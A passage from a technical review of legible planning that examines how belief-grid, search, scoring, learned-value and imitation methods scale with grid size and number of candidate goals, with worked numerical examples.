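A planner that searches forward from the start is more sensitive to distance. If it simulates each option all the way to the goal and plans again after every move, the number of simulated steps grows with the square of the distance. Two random cells are on average 6.6 steps apart in an open 10 × 10 grid and 50 steps apart in a 75 × 75 grid, so the larger grid needs about 57 times as many simulated steps for the same number of simulations per move. The search tree is also deeper, so those simulations cover a smaller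 fraction of it.

Extra goals add little to this kind of search, because each one adds only a number to the observer's belief. The test results fit this, since with 625 states the legible MDP failed on 40% to 60% of pairs whether the maze had 3 goals or 10.

The number of goals matters much more to a planner that puts the belief on a grid. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, a grid point is a way of sharing ten tenths among N goals, and there are

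(N + 9)! / (10! (N − 1)!)

ways to do this. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that, for a POMDP, interpolating between grid points with fixed weights amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with one state per point. A legible MDP needs a copy of the grid for every physical state. The table gives the number of state values for a maze with 625 states, leaving out those that the grid planner needs to compute the observer's Q-values.

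| Goals | Grid points | Values with a belief grid | Values for a PoLMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6,875 | 1,875 |
| 3 | 66 | 41,250 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 1.9 million | 4,375 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 58 million | 6,875 |

A table of 58 million values takes less than half a gigabyte, so ten goals are still possible. But halving the grid spacing to 0.05 increases the number of points to about 10 million and the size of the table to about 50 gigabytes. A planner such as Grid-RTDP, which updates only the states that its simulated runs visit, may need far less memory.

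Planning further ahead can require a finer belief grid. *Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata* (2012) considers a grid in which beliefs in the same cell differ by at most δ. The grid has (1/δ)^n cells, where n is the number of states, and the true Q-values within a cell differ by at most δ / (1 − γ). If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the same guarantee needs a δ ten times smaller, which multiplies the number of cells by 10^n. In a legible MDP, the number of goals takes the place of n. The bound on Q-values doesn't apply there, because the values in observer-aware planning can jump between neighbouring beliefs.

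If the observer sees only part of the behaviour, a regular grid over her beliefs is no longer practical, because with 625 positions and six goals, each belief would consist of 3,750 probabilities instead of six.

Classical planners have a different bottleneck, which is the number of planning problems they must solve. To score a plan, Persiani and Hellström check after each step how well the plan so far fits each candidate goal, and each check is a planning problem. Their optimal logistics plans average 31 steps, so scoring 200 plans of that length takes up to about 25,000 planning problems with four goals and 62,000 with ten. Plans that begin with the same steps can share some of this work.

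### A cheap score that struggles with many goals

A robot that has to react within a fraction of a second can avoid planning for legibility altogether. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that share control with a person and use their movements to show which goal they think the person has. At every time step, the robot can score an action by

log P(a | θ*) − the highest log P(a | θ) among the other goals,

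where θ* is the goal the robot has inferred and P is the probability that a person with a given goal would choose that action. This takes one probability per goal, with no belief grid and no search. On the two-goal grid with β = 1, if the inferred goal is A, Left scores 2, Up scores 0 and Right scores −2.

The score compares the inferred goal only with its strongest rival. Suppose there is a third goal, C, at (−2,−3). Left now scores 0 because it suits C as well as A, and Up still scores 0 because it suits B as well as A. But either step raises a Bayesian observer's belief in A from 0.33 to 0.47, because it makes one of the rivals unlikely. With ten goals, an action that rules out eight rivals but suits the ninth scores 0, the same as an action that suits all ten. As the number of goals grows, some rival is more likely to share the best action, so the score becomes less useful for choosing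 between actions.

### Agents that learn their values

Tables become impractical when the state includes several moving things. In the foraging game on a 20 × 20 grid, two agents and six food items that may or may not still be there give about 10 million states. In the pursuit game, two hunters and seven prey on the same grid give about 10²³. Faria and colleagues therefore estimated the Q-values with neural networks, specifically double deep Q-networks, which are less prone to overestimating values.

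Every method that compares goals needs values or a policy for each goal. Training a separate network per goal multiplies the training time. A faster option is to train one network that takes the goal as part of its input and run it once for each candidate goal. This network still has to work well for every candidate, including goals the agent never pursues.

Errors in learned values affect the agent's estimate of the observer's belief. Suppose the network overestimates the value of Up by 0.3 whenever the goal is A, and all its other values are exact. An agent on the two-goal grid that walks straight up gives the observer no information, so her belief in A stays at 0.50. The table shows the belief the agent calculates instead.

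| Steps Up | Calculated belief in A, β = 1 | Calculated belief in A, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The error grows with every step because it is always in the same direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. A high β worsens the error because small differences between Q-values then count as strong evidence.

The PoLMDP score is also sensitive to an error that doesn't affect the softmax observer. If the network overestimates every value for A by 0.5, the softmax probabilities don't change, because the error cancels when the rule divides by the sum over actions. The PoLMDP score doesn't divide by this sum, so with β = 1, Up at (0,0) scores 0.62 instead of 0.50, and A looks like the more likely goal wherever the agent goes. Networks trained separately for each goal could easily differ by a constant like this.

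Legible behaviour can also take an agent to states where its value estimates are least reliable. In an example from Faria and colleagues, the optimal agent passes close to the other food items, while the legible one keeps as far from them as possible. An agent that has learned to walk straight to its goal has little experience of such detours, so unless it explored widely during training, it has to estimate the values along the legible route from few examples.

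Testing with a simulated observer may not reveal these errors. Persiani and Hellström report a belief of 0.51 for their most legible tunnel agent, but the observer holding that belief judges actions by the agent's own trained policies. Any mistake in those policies affects the agent and the observer in the same way, but wouldn't be shared by a person watching the tunnel.

The methods also become harder to scale as the number of agents grows. With ten agents and ten goals, each agent in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* keeps beliefs that total 100 numbers, whereas a belief over every combination of its nine teammates' goals would need a billion. The total is small because the framework treats the teammates as independent. But it also assigns each sub-goal to a single agent, so if one teammate is clearly heading for a certain exit, the others probably aren't. Separate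 beliefs can't represent this dependence.

### Goals that nobody can list

When an agent could be heading almost anywhere, a designer can approximate this by making every cell of the grid a candidate goal. The PoLMDP planner could still handle this, and would solve 626 MDPs for a grid of 625 cells. But a long list of candidate goals also changes which behaviour makes the agent's goal clear.

Suppose an observer thinks the agent might be heading for any cell of an 11 × 11 grid centred on (0,0), and interprets its path with Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. The agent takes a shortest route to A at (−2,3). When it gets there, the observer's belief in A is only 0.07, because the agent could just as well be heading for a cell further up or to the left. Her belief was 0.98 when B was the only alternative. She can't be sure of the goal until the agent stops, but she is 97% sure that it lies to the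 upper left of the start.

If the agent only needs to show that its goal is in this upper-left region, the best route is different. The observer initially gives the region a probability of 0.21.

| First two steps | Belief that the goal is to the upper left | Belief in A when the only alternative is B |
|---|---|---|
| Left, Left | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Left, Up | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Up, Up | 0.44 | 0.50 |

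With two goals, the agent should go sideways first. With goals everywhere, it should move diagonally, because the observer needs evidence about both directions.

The target variable in Lepers and colleagues' model could represent a region of cells instead of a single cell. In one of their mazes, the agent only had to show that it wasn't behaving randomly. It went straight to a visible cell that suited all three possible goals and did not try to show which goal it had. A coarser target simplifies the reward, but the planner still has to track the probability of every cell, because the observer's belief about the region depends on them.

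A policy that imitates demonstrations doesn't need a value for each goal. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) builds on diffusion policies, which start from a random sequence of actions and remove the noise step by step, guided by what the robot observes. The policy also takes a style as input, so the same network can produce legible or predictable movements. The paper gives f(t) = t as a weight that emphasises early steps, but this weight grows during the movement. Whoever provides a legible demonstration still has to know which other goals the movement should rule out.

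Even a list of every possible destination would leave out some of the aims that people attribute to agents. In the study by Hilpert and colleagues, some people thought a robot was exploring, and one wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind." To include exploration among the softmax observer's possible aims, a designer needs Q-values for it, and therefore a reward function that rewards good exploration.
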